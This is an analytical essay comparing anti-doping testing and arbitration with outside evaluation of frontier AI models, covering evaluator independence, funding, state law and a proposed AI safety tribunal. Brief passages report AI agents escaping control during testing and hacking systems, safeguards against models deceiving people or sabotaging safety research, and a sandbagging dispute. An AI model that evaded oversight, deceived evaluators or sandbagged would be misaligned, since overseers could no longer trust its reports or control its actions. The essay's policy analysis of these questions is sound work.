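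The International Testing Agency, a nonprofit foundation in Lausanne, began work in 2018. Federations and event organizers hire it to run their testing, so that their own officials no longer choose whom to test or handle the results. In September 2026, it announced a positive test at the Asian Games on behalf of the Olympic Council of Asia, according to the agency's *Asian Games Aichi-Nagoya 2026*. But federations and organizers are still its customers, and a federation that wanted less testing could buy less, or perhaps hire another tester.

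In June 2026 a WADA working group also proposed that the host country's national anti-doping agency should have no part in planning tests, selecting athletes to test or managing results at major events. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) quotes WADA's president, Witold Banka, as saying that this would protect events from allegations of bias, "whether justified or not." Frodyma's *WADA Discusses Need for Independent Testing at Major Events* (2026) reports that USADA disagreed.

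WADA's executive committee unanimously approved a narrower version on September 10. From January 1, 2027, the host country's anti-doping agency may not help plan tests or choose which athletes to test at the Olympic and Paralympic Games. Sample collectors from the host country may not test that country's athletes unless no other arrangement is practical. WADA let federations choose whether to apply the rule to their own major events because it had heard complaints about cost and logistics. *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026), from China's state news agency, reports that the White House drug policy director, Sara Carter, had urged the Olympic committee's representatives to vote against the change. She argued that it could raise costs, complicate the 2028 Los Angeles Games and make it harder to keep them clean.

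The first Games under the rule will be in Los Angeles, so Americans may suspect that WADA aimed it at them. WADA's athlete representative denied that it was a criticism of national agencies. The practical change may be modest, since WADA says an independent process already applied at the Olympics. The objection about cost is reasonable, but the rule removes a conflict of interest, because a host agency that chose whom to test could protect its own country's stars without tampering with any samples.

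### The unpaid American dues

The United States has withheld its contributions to WADA since 2024 because of the Chinese swimmers' case and WADA's earlier handling of Russian doping. *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (Mile. A Minute., 2026) reports that the country owes $11.4 million, including almost $4 million for 2026.

The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so WADA can lose two dollars for every dollar a government doesn't pay. WADA's 2027 budget is 8.5 percent higher than its 2026 budget, which implies about $51.9 million for 2026. The American dues for 2026 are 7.6 percent of that budget, and the loss rises to about 15 percent if WADA also loses the matching money. WADA has already cut travel, left jobs vacant and reduced research funding. Russia hasn't paid in full either, though it blames banking sanctions.

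So a large funder can put pressure on a tester, though the pressure may not work. WADA still defends its decision on the swimmers, and it raised its budget and approved the host-country rule against American wishes. The United States automatically lost its seat on the executive committee by not paying, which helps explain why the vote was unanimous. The American government may be right that WADA needs reform, but if withholding money is a legitimate way to demand a stricter tester, a government that wants a more lenient one can use the same method.

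### Who sets the terms of an AI evaluation

An AI developer usually has more control over its evaluators than a sports federation has over anti-doping testing. The table compares an international athlete's test with the typical outside test of an unreleased model, and this comparison is an inference.

| Decision | Doping control | Frontier model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | The organization that orders the test | The developer |
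| Who grants access? | The rules; refusing is an offense | The developer |
| Who sets the time? | The testing body and the laboratory | The developer, through its release date |
| Who pays? | Sports bodies and governments | Philanthropists, governments or the developer |
| Who decides what to publish? | The Code, for proven violations | The contract, usually |

A developer can influence an evaluator without threatening it. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with a company to get access to its next model, which may discourage them from publishing awkward findings. This applies even to unpaid evaluators, such as METR in its agreement with Anthropic.

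Evaluators have also faced very low limits on how many questions they could send, and developers have changed models in the middle of a test, which invalidated the earlier results. Companies often won't promise not to train on the evaluator's questions. Some don't name their outside testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions third-party testing without saying who did it, so outsiders can't ask the testers whether they agree with the published summary.

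OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI's agreement with Epoch kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and answers, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch later apologized for not being more open and arranged to withhold the answers to 50 problems from OpenAI.

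OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25 percent of the mathematics problems. When Epoch tested the released model in April 2025, it got about 10 percent. OpenAI had used more computing power and had tested a different model in December, so the gap doesn't prove cheating. But Epoch published the lower score even though it had taken OpenAI's money. An evaluator might find it harder to publish a safety result that could stop a release than a mathematics score.

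### Days or months

Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and that developers often compress them to days. They consider lack of time and resources perhaps the biggest obstacle to rigorous work. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but had given some less than a week with o3. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

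Suppose that a team takes 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability and has the same chance of finding it each day until it does. Its chance of success within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60). In two weeks, about the length of METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1, the chance would be 21 percent. In six months it would be 95 percent. These figures are illustrative. A larger team, or one that used AI agents to run tests in parallel, might need much less time, but the evaluator would have to afford it and the developer would have to allow enough queries.

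A six-month wait before each release would be a heavy burden on developers. A shorter wait might be enough if the model were retested soon after release and the developer had agreed in advance how it would respond to a bad result. Whatever the wait, anyone who reports that a model passed should include how long the evaluator had to test it.

### Governments as testers

A government institute doesn't need fees from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. That budget is larger than WADA's. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, has much less money. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 to set up CAISI's predecessor.

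Public funding doesn't guarantee a testing institute access to models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to test major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded, but Anthropic could still decline to let it examine Mythos 5.1 before release.

Governments also have interests in the results of testing. When the Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025, it gave the agency the job of representing American interests abroad, including by opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An agency with a duty to promote its country's companies has much the same conflict of interest as a host country's anti-doping agency choosing which foreign athletes to test. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese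 company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be correct, and others can check them because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

Brundage and colleagues prefer that most auditors be private, under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain specialists and to keep up with the industry, and that one institution shouldn't hold too much power over AI. Joint testing by institutes from several countries would be another way to reduce national bias, though a company could still refuse to take part.

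### Who else could choose and pay

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors' pay not depend on their findings and that lead auditors not own shares in the company they audit. They also propose that audit firms avoid relying heavily on any one client and keep consulting separate from auditing. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed, earned $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

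According to the paper, other professions treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence when the client supplies about 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. This threshold would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because five developers sharing the cost of an evaluator equally would each supply 20 percent.

These rules still let the company choose its auditor, and Brundage and colleagues want to move away entirely from audited companies paying their auditors directly. They list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of money, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. They wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

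The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. In this group, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent and the factories cut their pollution.

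The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money alone mattered. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether an AI model has a dangerous ability. But the changes would be fairly easy to copy. A central body could collect fees from developers, assign evaluators at random from a qualified list and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. With only a handful of qualified evaluators in each field, random assignment would make little difference at first, but at least developers wouldn't choose their own evaluators.

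Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Shared funding would make an evaluator less dependent on any single company, but it wouldn't protect against interests the companies share. WADA's split between sport and governments guards against this, but the United States' unpaid contributions show that a funder can still cause trouble. An AI body would therefore do better with a compulsory levy, set several years ahead, than with annual contributions that a member can withhold.

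Licensed private verifiers are another option. California's 2025 bill SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits. This protection would give companies a strong reason to submit to testing, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier, so the state would have to check the verifiers' work and be willing to revoke licenses.

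### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose with each new frontier model how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Legislators removed independent audits from an earlier version of the bill. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law on this point. Both laws at least show when a developer has had no outside testing.

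The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, although they may do the work themselves. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must also use independent outside evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues note that this applies only if the company can find qualified ones. A company can also skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed. The developer will normally be the first to make that comparison.

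The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the closest AI law has come to the rule that an athlete may not refuse a doping control officer. As a further penalty, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion about any information a company withholds without a good reason.

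## Arbitration awards and court rulings

AI developers can challenge European Commission fines in court. International doping disputes end at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal whose awards Swiss judges can overturn only on narrow grounds. The rules of proof in these hearings favor the laboratory. Some athletes have spent years arguing in ordinary courts that sports bodies had no right to send them to CAS.

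### What each side has to prove

If a laboratory finds a steroid in both of a cyclist's sample bottles and she contests the charge, the anti-doping agency bringing the case must prove that the steroid was in her sample, but not that she took it on purpose, was careless or even knew about it. This rule, called strict liability, is part of the World Anti-Doping Agency's Code. Without it, an agency would have to find out how the drug got into her body, which it can rarely do, and almost any athlete could blame a drink or a supplement.

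The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) accepted strict liability early but insisted that sports bodies write the rule clearly. In 1995 its arbitrators wrote that "the rule-makers and the rule-appliers must begin by being strict with themselves" when they cleared Chris Quigley, an American shooter who had taken medicine containing a banned stimulant. They cleared him because his federation's rules were ambiguous about whether intent mattered.

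The agency must prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction," the intermediate standard that USADA also had to meet in cases without a positive test. The Code sets no percentage for this standard but requires panels to consider how serious the allegation is. When the burden is on the athlete, she usually has to show only that her account is more likely true than not.

Panels also presume that an accredited laboratory followed WADA's standard. To overcome that presumption, the cyclist must show that the laboratory probably departed from the standard and that the departure could reasonably have caused the finding. The agency must then prove that the departure did not cause it. For example, if the laboratory had left her urine in a warm room, bacteria might have altered its natural steroids, but it is hard to see how warmth could have produced a synthetic steroid.

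A second presumption is that WADA's approved methods are scientifically valid. An athlete who wants to dispute a method must first notify WADA, which may then join the case. If the case is before CAS, WADA can also require the panel to appoint a scientific expert.

Strict liability determines whether an athlete broke the rule, but the length of her ban depends on fault. *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a guide to the new edition by the law firm Bird & Bird, sets out the bans for steroids and other drugs that athletes seldom take by accident.

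| What the athlete can establish | Usual ban |
|---|---|
| None of the points below | 4 years |
| How the drug got in, and that taking it had nothing to do with sport | 3 years |
| How the drug got in, and that she didn't dope intentionally | 2 years or less |
| Not how it got in, but scientific evidence that rules out intentional doping | 2 years, in exceptional cases |
| A contaminated source, and no significant fault | From a reprimand to 2 years |
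| No fault at all | None |

The three-year ban is new, as is the wide definition of a contaminated source, which now includes food, drinks and contact with other people or shared equipment. Under the previous edition, an athlete who ate contaminated meat could be banned for at least a year unless she proved she bore no fault at all, while one who took a contaminated supplement could receive only a reprimand.

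The new edition also makes it harder for an agency to drop a case quietly. Before departing from the normal process after a positive test, an agency must get a written opinion from an independent expert. A decision like the one CHINADA made about the 23 swimmers would probably need such an opinion. More decisions will be open to appeal, normally within 21 days, and that period can start when the other side hands over the complete file.

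### What the second bottle can check

The cyclist can request records of both analyses, and the second test protects her against a mistake with the first bottle.

But the same laboratory usually tests both bottles with the same method. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating any one bottle, and that the method has a 1 in 2,000 chance of misidentifying a harmless compound in the athlete's urine as the steroid. Testing the second bottle cuts the chance that both are contaminated to one in a million. But the harmless compound is in both bottles, so the overall chance of a false positive is still about 1 in 2,000. The same applies to any other error that the two tests share.

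Some analytical chemists complain that the laboratory's records don't let athletes look for shared errors. The standard package describes how the laboratory handled and measured the sample, but it has often left out the full operating procedures and the validation data, which would show how often the method goes wrong. This makes the paperwork easier for an athlete to check than the chemistry. The analysts who test the B sample also know what result to expect. An athlete may struggle to find an expert too, because many of the scientists who understand the methods best work in laboratories that need WADA's accreditation.

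Athletes sometimes win by challenging the science. In 2013 CAS cleared the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu of using growth hormone because WADA had not shown that it had reliably set the limit for a positive test. The panel still suspected that he had used it. This counts in the system's favor, since the arbitrators followed the evidence to a result they seem to have disliked. But Veerpalu was an Olympic champion with a team of scientists supporting him, and the next edition of the Code added the presumption that WADA's methods and limits are valid.

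### The cost of finding a contaminated pill

In August 2024 the tennis player Iga Świątek, then ranked first in the world, tested positive for a trace of trimetazidine, the drug in the Chinese swimmers' case. Tennis's integrity agency suspended her provisionally on September 12. Her team had her medicines and supplements analyzed and found the drug in melatonin tablets she took for jet lag and sleep. The agency lifted the suspension on October 4, and in November she accepted a one-month ban.

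Świątek told Polish television that she had spent about $70,000 on a lawyer and €15,000 on tests and experts. Although CAS charges little for most disciplinary appeals, each side generally pays for its own lawyers and scientists. Świątek could easily afford what she spent, but many lower-ranked professionals don't earn that much in a year. A player with so little money might never have proved that the same tablets were contaminated.

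An athlete's ability to prove contamination depends on whether the suspected source can still be tested, as well as on money. Świątek still had some of the tablets, but an athlete can't test meat she has already eaten. The British player Tara Moore blamed contaminated meat in Colombia for her positive test in 2022. A tribunal cleared her after 19 months, but CAS overturned the decision in 2025 and imposed a four-year ban, because a majority of the panel thought she hadn't shown that meat could explain the amount of banned substance in her sample.

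The 2027 Code may increase the pressure on athletes who can't pay for a defense. An athlete who faces a ban of less than four years can have it cut by a quarter if she admits the violation within 20 days of the charge. This helps athletes who doped, but an innocent athlete who can't afford an expert might also accept the reduction.

### Why proof of a scheme did not convict 28 athletes

The International Olympic Committee had no ordinary positive tests to rely on when it disqualified Russian athletes over the swapping of urine samples at Sochi and banned them from the Olympics for life. Of those athletes, 39 appealed. On February 1, 2018, eight days before the next Winter Games opened, the Court of Arbitration for Sport annulled the sanctions on 28. It found that the other 11 had committed violations but reduced their lifetime bans to exclusion from the coming Games.

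CAS said its panels' role was to judge 39 individual cases, not to decide whether an organized scheme had existed. The committee couldn't rely on strict liability, which applies to a substance found in an athlete's own sample. To prove that an athlete had taken part in a swap, it needed evidence about that athlete's conduct.

Two of the cases show the difference. The skier Alexander Legkov was on the list of protected athletes, but Grigory Rodchenkov had not seen him take drugs or hand over clean urine. Scratches on a bottle were not enough to prove either, so Legkov got his gold medal back. The bobsledder Alexander Zubkov's samples contained more salt than a healthy person's urine could. The panel concluded that somebody had swapped the samples and that Zubkov had taken part, and he lost his two gold medals.

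A panel could reasonably think most of the 28 were involved and still clear them all. If the list and the scratches made it 70 percent likely that each athlete had knowingly taken part, convicting all 28 would punish about eight innocent people. The standard of comfortable satisfaction presumably requires more than 70 percent, although no panel has given a number. CAS's secretary general said at the time that the ruling did not declare the 28 innocent.

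The Olympic committee then declined to invite some of those athletes to the Games, and CAS upheld that decision too. The arbitrators treated withholding an invitation as a question of eligibility rather than a punishment, so the committee could act on a suspicion too weak to support a ban. It makes sense to require less evidence for a precaution than for a punishment, although the outcome looks inconsistent and was certainly hard on any innocent athletes. The same distinction is useful for AI.

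### Whether athletes agreed to arbitration

Arbitration normally depends on consent. An elite athlete who refuses arbitration at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) can't compete, so her agreement is little evidence that she wants it. Sports organizations also have considerable influence over the body that runs CAS and chooses the arbitrators on its list.

Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, challenged this arrangement for more than a decade. Her federation banned her for two years in 2009 because of abnormal blood values, without a positive test, and CAS upheld the ban. She denied doping and blamed an inherited blood condition. She took her case to the European Court of Human Rights, which heard it together with the case of Adrian Mutu, a footballer who owed his former club more than €17 million after testing positive for cocaine. She also sued for damages in Germany, where the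 Federal Court of Justice rejected her claim in 2016 because she had agreed to arbitration.

The third important case involved RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club that FIFA had punished for selling investors a share in its players' future transfer fees. CAS and the Swiss courts upheld the punishment, and Belgian courts then treated the matter as closed.

| Ruling | What the court held | What it did not hold |
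|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, *Mutu and Pechstein*, October 2018 | Pechstein had no real choice, so CAS had to give her a fair trial. Refusing her a public hearing violated her rights. By five votes to two, CAS was independent enough. | That compulsory arbitration is unlawful, or that Pechstein was innocent |
| German Constitutional Court, June 2022 | The Federal Court of Justice was wrong to uphold the arbitration agreement without properly considering that CAS rules gave her no right to a public hearing. | That CAS lacks independence, or that anybody owed her damages |
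| EU Court of Justice, *RFC Seraing*, August 2025 | If a dispute concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU, courts there must be able to review a CAS award against the basic principles of EU law. | That CAS is biased, that its awards are void, or that courts must rehear every case |

CAS has allowed athletes to request public hearings in disciplinary cases since 2019. Pechstein's German case went back to a lower court, and she and the skating federation settled in 2025, so no court issued a final ruling on whether she should receive damages.

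*RFC Seraing* could also matter for doping cases, because the EU court held in 2006 that anti-doping rules must respect competition law. A professional cyclist might ask a court in France or Belgium to decide whether a ban is proportionate, though not necessarily to reconsider the laboratory analysis. The three rulings allow compulsory arbitration on conditions that include independent arbitrators, a public hearing on request and, in the EU, access to a court that can correct serious legal errors.

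### OpenAI and the Midas Project

AI has no counterpart to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. When a developer and an evaluator disagree about a model, their contract usually determines what the evaluator may publish, and the developer decides whether to release the model. A critic without a contract can publish a complaint or take it to a regulator. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

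The law largely leaves the content of the safety rules to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own practices while giving government the power to verify what they say. A developer must publish a safety framework and then follow it, so a dispute may depend on what the company meant by its own words.

The first public dispute of this kind began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to be in place before a model with that rating is released, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI listed several, including automated monitoring and restricted access to some abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out other required safeguards meant to stop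 a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said those extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It believed the model lacked this kind of autonomy but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that a weaker OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

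There are two disputes here, one over what the framework means and one over what the model could do. On the first, a panel that followed the *Quigley* award might read an ambiguous rule against the company that wrote it. Lawyers can't settle the second without more testing.

The Midas Project's second allegation is simpler. OpenAI's new framework, published in May 2026, commits it to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that no tiers appeared in the system cards for the next three releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described an older framework as the foundation of its approach and the new one as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements.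 But the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control. This allegation looks stronger than the first, unless OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them and its framework allows that.

Nobody appears to have ruled on either allegation. In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. It sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but over the intrusion at Hugging Face and other incidents. The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the hack and that Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, considers this a mistake.

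The suit still bears on safety claims because the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

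### What an AI tribunal would need

We can infer from sport how a specialist tribunal for such disputes might work. It would first need claims precise enough to judge, so before release a developer would register each important claim with the model version, the threshold, the tests and the result that would prove it wrong. If OpenAI had registered in advance exactly when its extra safeguards applied, half of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been unnecessary. Anthropic's claim about CB-2 would need the same precision.

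Somebody must also be able to bring a case. If any critic could, competitors and campaigners might bring more cases than the tribunal can handle, but if only the regulator could, it may decline to and give no reasons. The independent expert in the 2027 Code suggests a compromise in which a critic with specific evidence could require the regulator either to bring the case or to publish an independent opinion on why it should not.

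#### Who should prove what

In sport, the accuser carries the burden of proof because the accused has the most to lose from a mistake. An AI developer, however, makes the safety claim itself, holds most of the evidence and exposes other people to the risk. It would therefore be fairer if the critic first had to show a credible reason for doubt and the developer then had to show that its evidence supports the claim.

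The strength of proof a tribunal requires should depend on the measure it is considering, as it did for the Russian athletes. A temporary restriction is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* is the harm from wrongly leaving it unrestricted and *C* is the harm from wrongly restricting it. This is true when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *C*, the probability of danger needs to exceed only 10 percent. A finding that the company lied should require something closer to comfortable satisfaction.

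#### Evidence that the company wants to keep secret

California's dispute with OpenAI shows how hard it can be to get the records. The state announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It alleged in its complaint that OpenAI had since provided only "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). A coalition of state attorneys general has separately demanded that OpenAI preserve everything relevant to the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

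Developers have legitimate secrets, and some will go to court to protect them. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called a different California disclosure law a "trade-secrets-destroying" regime. A tribunal could appoint experts to examine the sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for auditors. They also want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

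Along with the experts' verdict, the critic should at least get the method, the error rates and a summary of the transcripts. Otherwise it would be like an athlete who receives the laboratory's result without its validation data. If the developer refused to produce important records, the tribunal could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. Doping panels may already draw such a conclusion when an athlete refuses to answer questions at a hearing.

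#### A second evaluator

The closest equivalent to a B sample would be a second evaluator testing the same stored version of the model. The second evaluator should first repeat the original test, to catch mistakes in how the first evaluator ran it, and then use a different method, to catch errors that repeating the test would miss. Either side should be able to request this second evaluation, whether the first result was reassuring or alarming.

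The tribunal would have to treat disagreement differently than sport does. In sport, the case is dropped when the B sample contradicts the A sample. If one evaluator found a dangerous ability and the other did not, dropping the case would favor the less thorough evaluator, so the tribunal should look at why they differed. The second evaluator can also be wrong, as the auditors were when they insisted that an honest model was sandbagging.

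#### Fast rulings and slow ones

At the Olympics, a special division of CAS aims to decide cases within 24 hours. In February 2022, it took a few days to rule that Kamila Valieva, a 15-year-old Russian figure skater who had tested positive, could keep competing in Beijing. CAS issued its final award, a four-year ban, almost two years later, in January 2024.

A two-year wait would be too long for AI, since developers now replace models within months. A tribunal could split its work the same way but with shorter deadlines, perhaps ten days to decide on temporary safeguards and three months for a final ruling. Disputes about missing documents, like the one over OpenAI's risk tiers, should take days, but disputes about what a model can do would take longer because the second evaluator needs time to test it.

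#### A penalty and a correction

Forlini gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. If a company thought it had a 20 percent chance of being caught and losing, the expected cost would be at most $200,000 per violation. That could easily be less than the cost of delaying a major release by a week. Larger fines would help, but the power to order a correction may matter more. The tribunal could require the developer to withdraw the claim, restore a safeguard or limit access until it had done the missing test.

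A developer would probably have to accept the tribunal to sell its most capable models, much as an athlete must accept CAS to race. European courts might then apply the reasoning in *Mutu and Pechstein*. It would therefore be wise to keep the companies from controlling the list of arbitrators, to hold hearings in public unless they would reveal secrets, and to let ordinary courts review the rulings.

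### Strict liability for an uncertain claim

Strict liability would work well for some safety claims. If a developer promises to publish a risk tier and doesn't, it has broken the promise whatever its intentions. The same is true if it says it tested the released version but tested a different one. Good faith could still reduce the penalty, as it does for an athlete.

Punishing a developer whenever a safety claim proves false would work badly for a judgment such as Anthropic's about CB-2. A steroid either was or wasn't in the athlete's sample, but a claim that a model probably lacks an ability can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. If a developer makes ten independent judgments of this kind and is right to be 90 percent confident in each, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will prove false. The developer would then be punished even though it had described its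 uncertainty accurately.

The developer could also easily protect itself, because it writes its own claims. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that expected a fine for every mistaken judgment could promise less or use vaguer language. For uncertain claims, a tribunal should instead ask whether the developer tested adequately, reported the unfavorable results and stated a level of confidence that the evidence supported.

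Strict liability for harm is a separate rule, under which a developer pays for the damage its model causes even if it took reasonable care and said nothing false. Florida included a strict liability claim in a lawsuit over ChatGPT filed in June 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). This rule gives companies a reason to reduce risks that outsiders can't see, and it doesn't discourage candid safety reports as much. But it does less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

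Under anti-doping rules, an athlete who tests positive at a race loses her result there even if she was blameless, but any ban depends on whether she was at fault. Uncertain safety claims by AI developers should be treated the same way. If later tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer should have to correct its safety claim and add the required safeguards at once, however careful it had been. It should be penalized only if it had been careless or dishonest.
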